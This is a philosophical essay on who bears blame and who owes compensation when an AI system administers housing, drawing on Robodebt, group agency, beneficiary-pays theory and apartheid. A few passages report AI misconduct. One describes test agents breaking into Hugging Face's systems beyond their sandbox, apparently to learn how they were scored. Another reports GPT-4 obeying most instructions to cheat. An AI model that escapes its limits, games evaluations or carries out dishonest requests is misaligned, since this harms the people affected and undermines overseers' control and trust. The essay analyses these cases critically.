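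The usual reply to Matthias is that people who deploy a machine are responsible for the kinds of harm they could foresee, even if they could not foresee the particular case. The owner of a vicious dog is responsible for its bites without knowing in advance whom it will bite. In the invented country, nobody can predict which families will lose their homes in a given year, but anyone who has read last year's figures knows that about 5,000 will. A minister might plead surprise in the first year, but by the third he knows the system's effects and is still using it.

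This reply seems right about blame, but it assumes that the person could have acted differently, which may not be true in an AI-run order. Ministers who handed over their powers could have kept them, and for some time could probably have taken them back. Once no one can overturn the system's decisions, the engineer can foresee the evictions and still be unable to stop them. She can still refuse to do her own work, and she is responsible for that choice.

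People can sometimes foresee a kind of harm from an AI system without being able to foresee the details. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Nobody ordered the break-in, and perhaps nobody could have predicted its target or purpose. But OpenAI chose to run the test and chose the barriers around it, and an escape is a fairly obvious hazard when testing agents' ability to break into systems. Whether anybody is to blame therefore depends on how much care the company took beforehand, as it would after a leak from a chemical plant.

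### Robodebt

Hundreds of thousands of people have already been wronged through a much simpler program, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It used averages to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme involved no AI in the present sense, and anyone could have checked its method with a pocket calculator.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program took a person's annual wages from tax records, averaged them over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded the money back. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed proof of what they had earned years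 before.

Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars in ten fortnights of full-time work, during which she claims no benefits. She earns nothing in the other 16 fortnights of the year and lives on benefits, and she reports all of this correctly. The program averages her earnings to 500 dollars a fortnight, so it counts 500 dollars of undeclared income in each of the 16 fortnights when she had none. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, it calculates an overpayment of 200 dollars for each of those fortnights. The result is a debt of 3,200 dollars, none of which she owes.

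Before the program, compliance officers sometimes used averaging as a last resort, after seeking information from the person and then from third parties such as employers. The program applied it to people who failed to respond, without an officer first looking for the missing information. This automation removed the step at which someone might have noticed that the student had been at lectures.

*Fearful and forceless*, an opinion article by Jones, puts the debts at 1.73 billion Australian dollars against 433,000 people, or about 4,000 each. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government recovered more than 750 million of this from almost 400,000 people, and links the scheme to a number of suicides. A former nurse interviewed for the article, just back from maternity leave, lost 11,500 dollars from her bank account overnight although she had agreed to pay in instalments. According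 to The New Daily (2023), the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and the government settled with the victims for 1.2 billion in 2020.

It is harder to establish who knew the scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 brief to its minister, Scott Morrison, mentioned the need for legislative change. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee the next month mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found the scheme lawful after officials gave him a misleading account of the advice.

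Yet the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that several people had believed in the scheme. Two of the officials who developed it honestly thought that it only automated the old last resort. Two others in the policy department at first thought that the law would have to change, but had talked themselves out of that view by the time the proposal reached cabinet. Morrison was presenting 51 budget proposals at once, and ministers on that committee worked mostly from short summaries.

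The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, referred six people to the anti-corruption body in a sealed chapter. That body at first declined to investigate, but took the cases up again after an official inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the body reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officials of the policy department in 2015 and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence fell short of the criminal standard and a criminal court could not hear key admissions witnesses had made to the investigators. Canberra Daily reports that the Attorney-General told parliament the same week that every investigation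 arising from the inquiry was over.

The program did what its designers told it to do, so this is not the responsibility gap Matthias described. The National Anti-Corruption Commission traces Withnell's conduct to entirely human causes: a branch that was profoundly ignorant of welfare law, a failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and a superior who pressed staff to meet it. The difficulty in the case was proving what each person had in mind.

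The number of people to blame also depends on the standard applied. Justice Murphy, who heard the victims' class action, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. That may settle the question of a criminal conviction, but Lepora and Goodin also count people as complicit if they were at fault for not knowing. A senior official who never asks whether students earn the same amount every fortnight has failed to learn something important that was easy to find out. The two corruption findings therefore give only a minimum for how many people were to blame, and the real number is very probably higher.

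Some of the remedies would be of little use under an AI-run order, because they depend on someone having the authority to change the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear way to get it reviewed, that departments publish their algorithms for experts to examine, and that a public body audit such systems. It also recommended that the law allow disciplinary findings against agency heads who had already left. Robodebt ended because Australia still had people with the authority to stop it. The government's chief legal adviser said in September 2019 that parts of the averaging broke the law, and the scheme stopped soon afterwards.

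### The institution as the wrongdoer

The Commonwealth of Australia, rather than any individual, paid the 1.2 billion. This suggests another answer to the puzzle, which is that the institution was the wrongdoer.

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the general idea in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organised group can hold views that its members do not. Imagine a housing board with three members that may evict a family only if the family is in arrears and another home is free. The first member thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only the first does, and the third thinks only the second does. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the board evicts the family, although two of the three members think the family should stay. The decision follows from the board's rules and belongs to the board.

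List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and weigh the considerations on each side, and has control over what it does. The Commonwealth easily meets these conditions in the Robodebt case. The legal advice of 2014 was in its files, whether or not any one person knew all the relevant facts, and it was able to pause the scheme in 2017 and end it in 2019. If the Commonwealth is the principal wrongdoer, premise 4 is false and officials can be complicit after all, since they can contribute to what an institution does. List and Pettit also hold that blaming a group does not acquit its members, who may still be responsible for carrying out its decisions or for organising it badly.

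A state is hard to punish, because it cannot go to prison and the money it pays out comes from taxpayers, some of whom were its victims. These difficulties do not change the verdict that it is responsible.

It seems that a ministry and its AI system can form a single wrongdoer in this way while the ministry can still reject the system's decisions, since the system then does for the ministry roughly what the voting rule does for the board. This becomes doubtful once nobody in the ministry can overrule the machine, because if the whole still weighs moral considerations, the machine must be doing the weighing. The group agency argument therefore works best for the years of the handover. After that, it depends on premise 3, the claim that the machine is not a moral agent.

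List takes up the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He suggests that governments should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party. A liability arrangement could make the supplier in the invented country pay the evicted families their 500 million a year, but it would not determine who deserves the blame.

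In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which blame vanishes when machines are introduced. They argue that such sinks come from decisions about how to design the technology and the office that uses it, rather than from the mere presence of machines. An institution can keep clear lines of human accountability, ensure that staff can check whether the system is working, and leave AI out of any task where it would damage the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability. In their view, if an institution does none of this, both it and someone within it have been negligent.

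Their account of bureaucracy also bears on the official's responsibility. They adopt the sociologist Max Weber's picture, in which a civil servant gives up much of his personal judgement and carries out orders as if he agreed with them. In return, he bears little or no blame for acts that comply with the rules, because somebody above him answers to elected politicians, who answer to the voters. In an AI-run order, nobody stands at the top of that chain. If the official's protection depended on somebody else being answerable, he has lost it even though he still defers and obeys, and following the system is a weaker defence than following a minister was.

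Schmitz and Bryson's argument is strongest when somebody is designing an institution. It applies less to a country where a responsibility sink formed between offices that each made a sensible purchase. They also observe that replacing many officials with one system removes the variety of consciences that helps a bureaucracy correct itself. When officials' consciences differ, somebody eventually questions an instruction or goes to the press.

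### Whether people use machines to avoid blame

Some people may hand a task to a machine because it makes them feel less responsible. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether delegation makes people cheat more. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them four extra cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, and the method of instructing the machine varied.

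| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

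A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are deterred from cheating because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Somebody who has to write "if I roll a two, report a six" cannot avoid that thought, whereas somebody who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine choose the method. In a later experiment, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some for a machine and some for another person. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. The vagueness of the instruction may therefore matter more than whether a machine receives it. If so, a minister who demands savings from his staff without asking how they will find them is spared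 much the same discomfort.

The machines were more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of the requests for full cheating at dice, while human agents carried out 42 per cent, even though complying would have earned them a bonus. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. An explicit ban on cheating at the end of the user's instructions prevented cheating better than general reminders about honesty. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

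None of this measures how officials behave. The participants were cheating to earn themselves a few cents, and at dice they had no visible victim. The official in the invented country earns nothing extra from an eviction, and he carries out a machine's orders, whereas the participants gave orders to one. If anything, he resembles the human agents, more than half of whom refused to cheat when told to, but they were giving up a bonus and he would be giving up his job. The dial is a better model for the ministers, who told a system to make housing more efficient and never had to write "evict 5,000 families." The comparison also counts against them, because people who choose a vague instruction to avoid an unpleasant thought have usually had some inkling of that thought.

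### Whether the machine could be the wrongdoer

Premise 3 may not stay true. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what an AI system would need to count as a person, and they draw their answer from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a person in the political sense has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and apply fair terms of co-operation, and normally to be moved by a desire to act on them. The other is a conception of the good, the capacity to form, pursue and revise an idea of a worthwhile life of one's own.

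Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding a principle and applying it to a case are matters of thinking. Desire is more contested. Some philosophers hold that wanting something is partly being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it, so a machine without feelings could not want anything. Others hold that being disposed to bring it about is enough. Rawls meant people to be able to share his conception of the person without first settling such disputes, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be wrong to build one side's answer into it.

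They do not believe that any current system has the two powers, or that the powers will appear by themselves as systems improve. The powers belong to somebody who exercises them over a whole life, which a program that runs for a few minutes and stops does not do. If artificial persons ever exist, it will most likely be because engineers set out to make them. Premise 3 therefore holds for now, and current systems cannot take the blame when someone says "the algorithm did it."

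Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are mainly concerned with what people would owe to such a system. But the sense of justice is also close to what blame requires, because it makes sense to blame only something that could have understood why its act was wrong and been moved by that. A thermostat or a flood fails this test. The system in the invented country would pass only if a complaint like the evicted families' could change its conduct, and there is little sign that it could, since the system gives them no hearing. It might still have a sense of justice and act against it, as people do, in which case it would be fully a wrongdoer.

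Sparrow's worry about punishment also applies here. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability depends on responding to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can suffer: they value their limited time and do not want to spend it in prison. An artificial person without feelings might therefore be blameworthy but impossible to punish. People already blame the dead, who cannot be punished either. But a family that demanded an answer from such a system might get an explanation, an admission of fault, even a change of policy, and still feel that nobody had suffered for what happened to them.

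Suppose that engineers do build such a system and that it evicts people knowing that this is unjust. The official would then be an accomplice again rather than a principal, but that would do very little to excuse him. A murderer who recruits a friend does not halve his own guilt, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among culprits. The company that built the system would also have to answer for making a wrongdoer and putting it in charge of housing. Parents do not usually answer for the crimes of their adult children, but they do not design a child for a particular post, as the company would have done with the system.

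## Profiting without taking part

The tenant contributed nothing to the eviction, so he cannot be blamed as an accomplice. But he is 60,000 better off because of it, and the family is 100,000 worse off. Perhaps he should compensate the family if the ministry that installed the system will not.

According to the beneficiary-pays principle, receiving benefits from a wrong can by itself create a duty to its victims. Judith Jarvis Thomson relied on it in 1973 to defend preferential hiring. She accepted that few of the young white men who would lose jobs under such a policy had wronged anyone, but thought it fair for them to bear some of the burden because they had profited from the community's wrongs.

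### Butt's argument

In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Butt imagines an island with four farmers, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. One works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos. The other three work less and harvest 200 each, until one of them secretly tries to divert the underground river towards her own land and botches the job. Her crop and one neighbour's fail, while the other neighbour's doubles to 400. The culprit kills herself. The neighbour with no crop will now starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos, and the hard worker could spare them most easily. Butt thinks they should come from the neighbour whose crop doubled, because she gained from the act that ruined the other's harvest.

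In this case somebody clearly has to help, and the only issue is who. An evicted family may be in no danger of starving, so Butt also needs a reason for moving their loss to somebody else at all. Applied to the tenant, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The family's loss is an injustice and not merely bad luck.
2. Anyone who condemns an act for the harm it does is committed to wanting that harm undone.
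3. The tenant can undo part of the harm by handing over what he gained, and he would be no worse off than if the eviction had never happened.
4. If he refuses because he would rather keep the money, his refusal undermines his condemnation.
5. So if the wrongdoers cannot or will not put things right, he ought to pay the family, up to the amount he gained.

Premise 2 applies to everyone who condemns the eviction, including residents who gained nothing from it, but premise 3 singles out the tenant. A resident who gained nothing and gives the family 1,000 ends up 1,000 poorer because of someone else's wrong, whereas the tenant only loses a windfall. This is a good reason to ask him first, though a sceptic may reply that losing a windfall still hurts.

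Robert Fullinwider attacked Thomson's argument with a story in which a man hires a firm to repave his drive, but an enemy swaps the instructions and the firm paves his neighbour's drive instead. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour may choose to pay for the work but has no duty to. Butt replies that the story seems convincing because it only considers making the neighbour pay the full price or nothing. Suppose the job cost £500, and the neighbour would have refused it at that price but gladly accepted it for £200. Charging him the full £500 would make him a victim too, but charging him £200 would not.

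Butt's later article *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014) gives a version of the case that is as favourable to the principle as possible. An enemy swaps a note, and a gardener cuts the wrong hedge into the shape of a peacock. The hedge's owner had wanted exactly this, and had written to the same gardener offering £1,000 but forgotten to post the letter. He answers the doorbell with the cash in an envelope and finds the neighbour, who has already paid for the work. Butt reports that audiences split sharply even over this version.

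For those who remain unconvinced, Butt offers the weaker principle that people can deserve blame for keeping such a benefit, whether or not anyone may force them to give it up. David Hume objected to paying a builder for repairs he had never agreed to, and Butt agrees that the law should not let builders charge for such work. But a man who watches a child drown beside his deckchair, when he could lift the child out with one hand, is contemptible even if the child had no right to his help. The weaker principle suits the tenant, since no court is likely to make him pay. In Butt's view, the tenant starts out innocent but becomes a wrongdoer if he doesn't act reasonably promptly once he has a duty to pay.

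### Other reasons to give a benefit up

Tom Parr, in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice* (2016), argues that a benefit is tainted if the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it. The recipient then has an extra reason to give it up, because it is bad for immoral plans to succeed. If a clique had the family evicted to reward a loyal supporter with their flat, the supporter could frustrate the plan by giving up the flat. But the tenant's case may involve no such plan. The ministries wanted housing used more efficiently, and if the AI system is not a moral agent, it has no immoral intentions to frustrate.

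Parr's account of taint also fails to cover some people who plainly should not keep what they have. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner imagines a gangster who leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter. His lawyer embezzles the money and buys a chalet. The gangster never meant the lawyer to have the money, so on Parr's account it is not tainted in the lawyer's hands, although the lawyer has less right to it than the granddaughter would have had.

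Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, argue that people who benefit from a wrong have a duty to its victims only if keeping the benefit sustains the harm. In one example, two strangers meet while sheltering in a café from a terrorist's bomb and later make a fortune in business together. They would never have met without the bomb, but it would be odd to say that they owe the injured a share. Keeping a benefit can sustain harm when somebody holds a thing, or its value, to which the victim still has a claim, as when a thief gives a stolen car to an innocent friend. It can also sustain harm when an institution gives somebody an advantage in violation of other people's claims to that advantage. For example, men promoted in a law firm that holds women back have a duty to those women, even if no woman can claim a particular post as hers.

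This account distinguishes among people who benefit from the evictions. A shop that sells suitcases to evicted families profits from their misfortune, but it takes nothing that belongs to them and owes them nothing. The tenant has their home and ideally would hand it back, but the system decides who lives where, so he can only offer money.

Yet keeping the money may not prolong the wrong. If the tenant burned his 60,000, the family would be just as badly off. Keeping it prolongs the wrong only if the family already has a claim to it, which a sceptic denies. That claim is easy to accept in the tenant's case because the flat was the family's. No part of the shareholder's dividend ever belonged to them, so the case against him has to rest on their claim to fair treatment by the institution that houses them.

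Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, are stricter. They imagine a man of 50 who discovers in his dead father's papers that a bribe got him into Harvard. The applicant who lost the place became a mechanic and has been in and out of jail. Goodin and Barry think the son must give up the cash value of what he gained, even if a fire has destroyed the waiting list and he knows only that the victim was one of 1,000 rejected applicants. In their view, not knowing whom to pay is no reason to keep the money. They compare this with laws that confiscate the proceeds of crime.

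The accounts disagree if the ministry relents and pays the family its full 100,000. On Butt's principle, the tenant then owes nothing, since no loss remains to be repaired. Barry and Wiens agree, but add that if a charity had paid instead, he might owe the charity. Goodin and Barry's reasoning implies that he should still give up his 60,000, perhaps to a fund for preventing such wrongs. That seems harsh, since he never chose his flat and keeping his gain no longer leaves anyone worse off.

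All of this assumes that a wrong took place. If nobody was responsible for the evictions, that responsibility gap would weaken the beneficiaries' duties as well as the wrongdoers'. Goodin and Barry are less strict about benefits that come from innocent mistakes. But they point out that a person who receives a neighbour's case of wine by mistake must hand it over, although the delivery driver did nothing wrong. The tenant is in much the same position, since he has something that belongs to somebody else. The absence of a wrongdoer would therefore weaken the shareholder's duty more than the tenant's.

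### Choosing to benefit and meaning to

Unlike the tenant, the shareholder sought out his benefit. Avia Pasternak argues in *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014) that this difference affects how much a person owes. She considers a company that knowingly buys from a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. If the factory cannot pay full compensation, the company may have to pay the workers more than it gained from the deal, because accepting the benefit was itself a wrong against them. By the same reasoning, the shareholder could owe more than he gained if he knew about the evictions when he bought his shares or kept them after finding out.

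In *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing* (2016), Robert Goodin and Pasternak argue that somebody who could not have avoided a benefit may still be at fault for intending to gain from the wrong. Suppose a second tenant has long wanted the flat next door, hears that the system is about to evict the family there, and arranges his affairs to be first in line. The system would have given him the flat anyway, but unlike the first tenant, he made the family's eviction part of his plans.

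In a different kind of case, a wrongdoer intends somebody else to benefit. Barry and Wiens give the example of the man who stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles in 1993 so that Steffi Graf could regain the top ranking. They find it implausible that Graf owed Seles more than other players who gained from Seles's absence did. This seems right, since a person has no control over what strangers do on their behalf.

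Unterreiner raises the difficulty for Pasternak's rule that some of the people who profit most from an injustice are fighting it. An anti-smoking campaigner draws a salary because tobacco kills people, and newspapers that oppose an unjust president gain readers. They benefit voluntarily, because they could have done other work, but it would be absurd to fine them for it. Unterreiner proposes that voluntary benefits are wrongful to the extent that a person seeks them for personal enrichment. On this view, a campaigner who welcomes rising teenage deaths because they will pay for his holiday acts wrongly, but one who does the same work and wants the deaths to stop does not.

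The proposal borrows from the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause as a side effect what they may not aim at. It explains how the two campaigners differ in character better than it explains what they owe. A newspaper that doubles its sales by exposing the evictions has received nothing the families have a claim to, so Barry and Wiens can acquit it without examining the editor's motives. If two shareholders receive the same dividend, one holding shares out of greed and the other to vote against the evictions, the families have lost as much in either case. Unterreiner accepts that a beneficiary may owe compensation whatever the motive. The activist shareholder deserves no blame for her 20,000, but she should probably pass on whatever part of it comes from the evictions.

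### When profit becomes contribution

Seeking a benefit can also help cause further wrongs. Suppose the system evicts one more family for every ten requests for a larger flat, and each evicted family loses 100,000. Each request then imposes an expected loss of 10,000, and a tenant who makes one knowing this contributes to the harm as well as benefiting from it. A tenant whom the system moved to a larger flat without a request has not added to this demand.

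The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that people in rich countries who buy clothes from sweatshops take advantage of an injustice and keep the gain, even though they do not set the wages. Barry and Wiens think these consumers also contribute to the injustice, because they help keep it in place by neither compensating the workers nor pressing for reform.

A shareholder clearly contributes if the company spends his money on extending the system. If he bought his shares from another investor, he contributes only by slightly raising demand for them and by how he votes. That contribution may be very small, but it is not so small if he votes for a bonus that rewards managers for each flat they clear.

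### What the tenant owes

Whoever is mainly responsible for the eviction should pay first, and should pay the full 100,000 whatever they gained. People complicit in it come next. The family has to turn to the tenant only if none of them pays, and the tenant owes at most 60,000. Goodin and Barry suggest that the public might cover the remaining 40,000. Neither the family nor the tenant deserves to bear it, and people who did not know whether they would become victims would sensibly agree to a small tax for protection. If all 5,000 homes a year went to tenants who gained as much as this one, the tenants would together owe 300 million, and covering the other 200 million would cost each resident 20.

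The figure of 60,000 assumes that the flat's price measures what it is worth to the tenant. If he cannot sell it, and would have paid only 25,000 for the extra space, he has gained only 25,000, and the public's share rises to 75,000. Butt admits that nobody but the tenant can check such a figure, which is one reason to doubt that courts could enforce the duty.

Suppose the tenant had saved 30,000 towards a larger flat. When the system gave him one, he spent the savings on a long holiday, knowing nothing about the family. Lawyers call this a change of position, a defence that can reduce or cancel a debt. Barry and Wiens discuss a man who spends 2,000 dollars in this way after somebody paves his drive, and they think he still owes something. One suggestion is that he pay what the holiday would have been worth to him if he had already spent his savings on the drive. If the tenant would have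 paid 5,000 for the holiday on those terms, he should give the family at least that. He also still has the flat, and might be able to pay the full 60,000 at 2,000 a year for thirty years. If he suspected where the flat came from before he booked the holiday, he loses the defence.

The tenant might never learn whether his flat came from an eviction. Suppose the system has moved 1,000 tenants into better flats, 300 of which came from evictions, and nobody can find out which. Goodin and Barry suggest that someone in this position could pay in proportion to the odds. If each tenant who benefited from an eviction gained 60,000, every tenant would pay 30 per cent of that, or 18,000. Together they would pay 18 million, which is what the 300 gained. But the other 700 would be paying for a wrong that never benefited them and would end up worse off than if it had not happened, which Butt's limit was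 meant to prevent. Under an ordinary government the tenants could demand to see the records, but in an AI-run order they may have to choose between overpaying and leaving the evicted families with nothing.

### How much of the dividend comes from the evictions

The shareholder's gain is harder to measure because the company also earns money from loans and medical care. Suppose the company makes a profit of 2 billion a year and he owns one hundred-thousandth of the company, so his share of the profit is 20,000. Suppose too that 100 million of the profit comes from reletting the homes it clears, and that he could have earned 12,000 by investing elsewhere. How much he gains depends on what we compare his 20,000 with.

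| Comparison | What he would have received | His gain |
|---|---|---|
| The company evicts nobody | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| The company evicts families and compensates them fully | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| He invests in another company | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| The system never rules the country, and he invests nowhere else | 0 | 20,000 |

Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, describes two definitions of benefiting from injustice. The usual definition is that a person benefits if the injustice leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. The second requires only that the injustice produced some good that the person ended up with. The first three rows of the table use the usual definition, and the last row is close to the second.

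The choice also depends on what the injustice is. Duus-Otterström points out that the injustice in climate change might be the emissions, the failure of governments to stop them, or the changing climate, and that each has different beneficiaries. If the wrong in the invented country is that a machine rules people who cannot overturn its decisions, the whole dividend is suspect. If the wrong is the evictions, only the first two rows matter. The third row measures how good the shareholder's other options were, and it would be strange if having better alternatives meant he owed the families less for the same dividend.

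The shareholder gains only 1,000 from the evictions, because a company that earns 20,000 from each eviction would stop evicting people if it had to pay 100,000 for each one. The 5,000 in the second row is his share of what the company owes, and it looks fair because payments on that basis would raise the full 500 million. If every shareholder gave up only the gain, each family would receive 20,000. A limit based on gain is reasonable for people who did nothing but benefit, but it leaves most of the loss uncovered when the harm far exceeds the profit. Asking the shareholder for more than 1,000 requires an argument that he contributed or chose to benefit, and both can be argued in his case.

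### Sceptics

Some philosophers think the beneficiary-pays principle adds nothing to more familiar ideas. Norbert Anwander (2005) and Fullinwider explain the convincing cases as restitution, the duty to return what belongs to somebody else. Restitution covers the tenant quite well, but it fits less well if the system wrongly removes one patient from a surgeon's list and treats another in her place. The second patient has nothing to return, because the first never owned the operation. Still, the second patient seems to owe the first more than a passer-by does, and restitution in the strict sense cannot explain why.

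Duus-Otterström suggests a looser kind of restitution for such cases, which moves resources towards where they would have been without the injustice, even if nobody owned them. Suppose a bribe deprives the best candidate of a job, and the man who gets it would otherwise have earned a fifth less. The best candidate never owned the extra pay, but he would have received it without the bribe. The idea may apply too widely, though. Duus-Otterström accepts that if one country invades another and wrecks its oil wells, a third country that sells more oil as a result has a special reason to help the victim. Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland, who devised both examples, think the third country has no such reason.

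A different criticism is that the principle favours some victims arbitrarily. Carl Knight (2013) imagines two people who are equally badly off, one because of a wrong that enriched a bystander and the other because of a natural event. In the invented country, the second might be a family who lost their home in a flood. Critics see no reason for the tenant to put the evicted family first, and would have him toss a coin or give each family 30,000. Duus-Otterström replies that the tenant has an extra reason to pay the evicted family, because only paying them undoes the wrong he gained from. He concedes that this reason may be only strong enough to break ties. If the flooded family were sleeping in the street and the evicted family had found another flat, the tenant should probably help the flooded family.

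In *What Is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?* (2020), Sigurd Lindstad argues that recent attempts to give the principle a rationale have failed. Christian Barry and Robert Kirby reviewed the objections in *Scepticism about Beneficiary Pays* (2017) and found some of them important, but thought the principle worth developing. In the invented country, the tenant and the shareholder would owe something even if Lindstad is right, because the tenant has the family's home and the shareholder chose an investment that helps to keep the system going. The principle matters most for people like the second patient, who did not take or choose anything.

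### Apartheid's beneficiaries

After apartheid, South Africa had to decide what people owed for prospering under an unjust system that most of them had not designed. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses committed under apartheid, held hearings on business in November 1997. Its 1998 report distinguished three degrees of involvement. Some companies had helped the state design and carry out its racial policies, above all in mining, where employers had sought laws that supplied them with cheap migrant labour. Others, such as arms manufacturers, had sold the state products they knew it would use for repression. The rest had made money from ordinary business in an economy shaped by apartheid.

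Lepora and Goodin would call the first group co-principals and the second accomplices. The third is closest to the tenant and the small shareholder, and the Commission had the most trouble with it. The Commission recognised that, taken to its logical conclusion, this category included companies that had paid for opposition parties and resistance movements, and so were in the same position as Unterreiner's campaigners but with more money.

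Many companies told the hearings that apartheid had cost them money by keeping workers unskilled and customers poor. They may have been right, since a free South Africa might have been so much richer that a furniture maker would have earned more even after paying its black workers properly. On the usual definition of benefiting, such a company gained nothing and owes nothing. Yet it kept money that it should have paid its workers. In a case like this, it makes more sense to ask what the company received through the injustice.

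The economist Sampie Terreblanche proposed taxing people with more than two million rand half a per cent of their wealth a year for ten or twenty years. The Commission listed a wealth tax among several options, along with a one-off levy on corporate and private income and a donation by every company on the Johannesburg stock exchange of 1 per cent of its market value. A company worth 10 billion rand would have given 100 million, whether it had made armoured cars or children's shoes. The donation was a crude measure, but it would have avoided years of argument over what each company had gained.

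The government adopted none of these. In April 2003 President Thabo Mbeki rejected a tax on companies and announced a single payment of 30,000 rand to each of the roughly 22,000 people whom the Commission had recognised as victims. This was less than a third of what the Commission had recommended, which was about 17,000 to 23,000 rand a year for six years. Goodin and Barry would have the public make up what beneficiaries cannot pay. In South Africa the government paid first, partly with taxes from people whom apartheid had impoverished, and the beneficiaries paid only what they volunteered.

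Victims of apartheid also sued foreign companies in the United States, accusing IBM of supplying technology for the identity documents that the state used to strip black South Africans of their citizenship. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim, partly because the victims had not plausibly alleged that IBM intended to help the state do this, rather than just knowing that it might. Lepora and Goodin think knowledge is enough for complicity, but the court required purpose, which is far harder to prove when a supplier's only aim is to make money.

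Mahmood Mamdani, a political theorist, argued in *Amnesty or Impunity?* (2002) that South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had looked for the wrong people. Its founding law required it to investigate killing, torture, abduction and severe ill-treatment, so it concentrated on individual perpetrators and victims of these acts. But the state had also forced about 3.5 million people out of their homes, and the Commission treated this mostly as background. Mamdani contrasted Rwanda, where many people had taken part in the killing and few had gained from it, with apartheid South Africa, which had relatively few perpetrators and many beneficiaries. He thought that by focusing on perpetrators, the Commission let beneficiaries feel that its work had nothing to do with them.

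The business hearings show that the Commission did not ignore beneficiaries altogether, but Mamdani's complaint about who received money is fair. Someone the police had tortured could qualify for the 30,000 rand, while a family that had only lost its house to a removal order usually could not. The 5,000 families evicted each year in the invented country would usually not have qualified either.

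## Administrators who stay to limit the harm

The official has a defence that the shareholder and the tenant lack. Suppose he deliberately loses four of his 50 eviction notices every year, so that four families keep their homes. He could not do this if he resigned, and he has to sign the other 46 to keep his post. His defence is the lesser-evil argument, that he stays in a wrongful institution to make its acts less bad. Many officials of the Third Reich used this argument after 1945, and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought it was a very poor one.

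Arendt fled Germany in 1933 and later reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Some of her critics objected that people who had not been there had no right to judge. Her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) is partly a reply to them. In it, she takes the usual defences of people who had served the regime and tries to show what is wrong with each.

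### Being only a cog

Defendants in the postwar trials often said that they had been cogs in a machine, unable to act on their own initiative, and that anyone in their place would have done the same. Arendt accepts this as a description of how such a state works. Anyone who explains a bureaucracy has to treat its staff as interchangeable parts, and in her view Hitler was the only person in the Third Reich who really made decisions. But a court tries an individual, so if he pleads that he was a cog, the judge can ask why he became one and why he remained one. The system still counts as a circumstance, much as a thief's poverty may count in his favour without excusing the theft.

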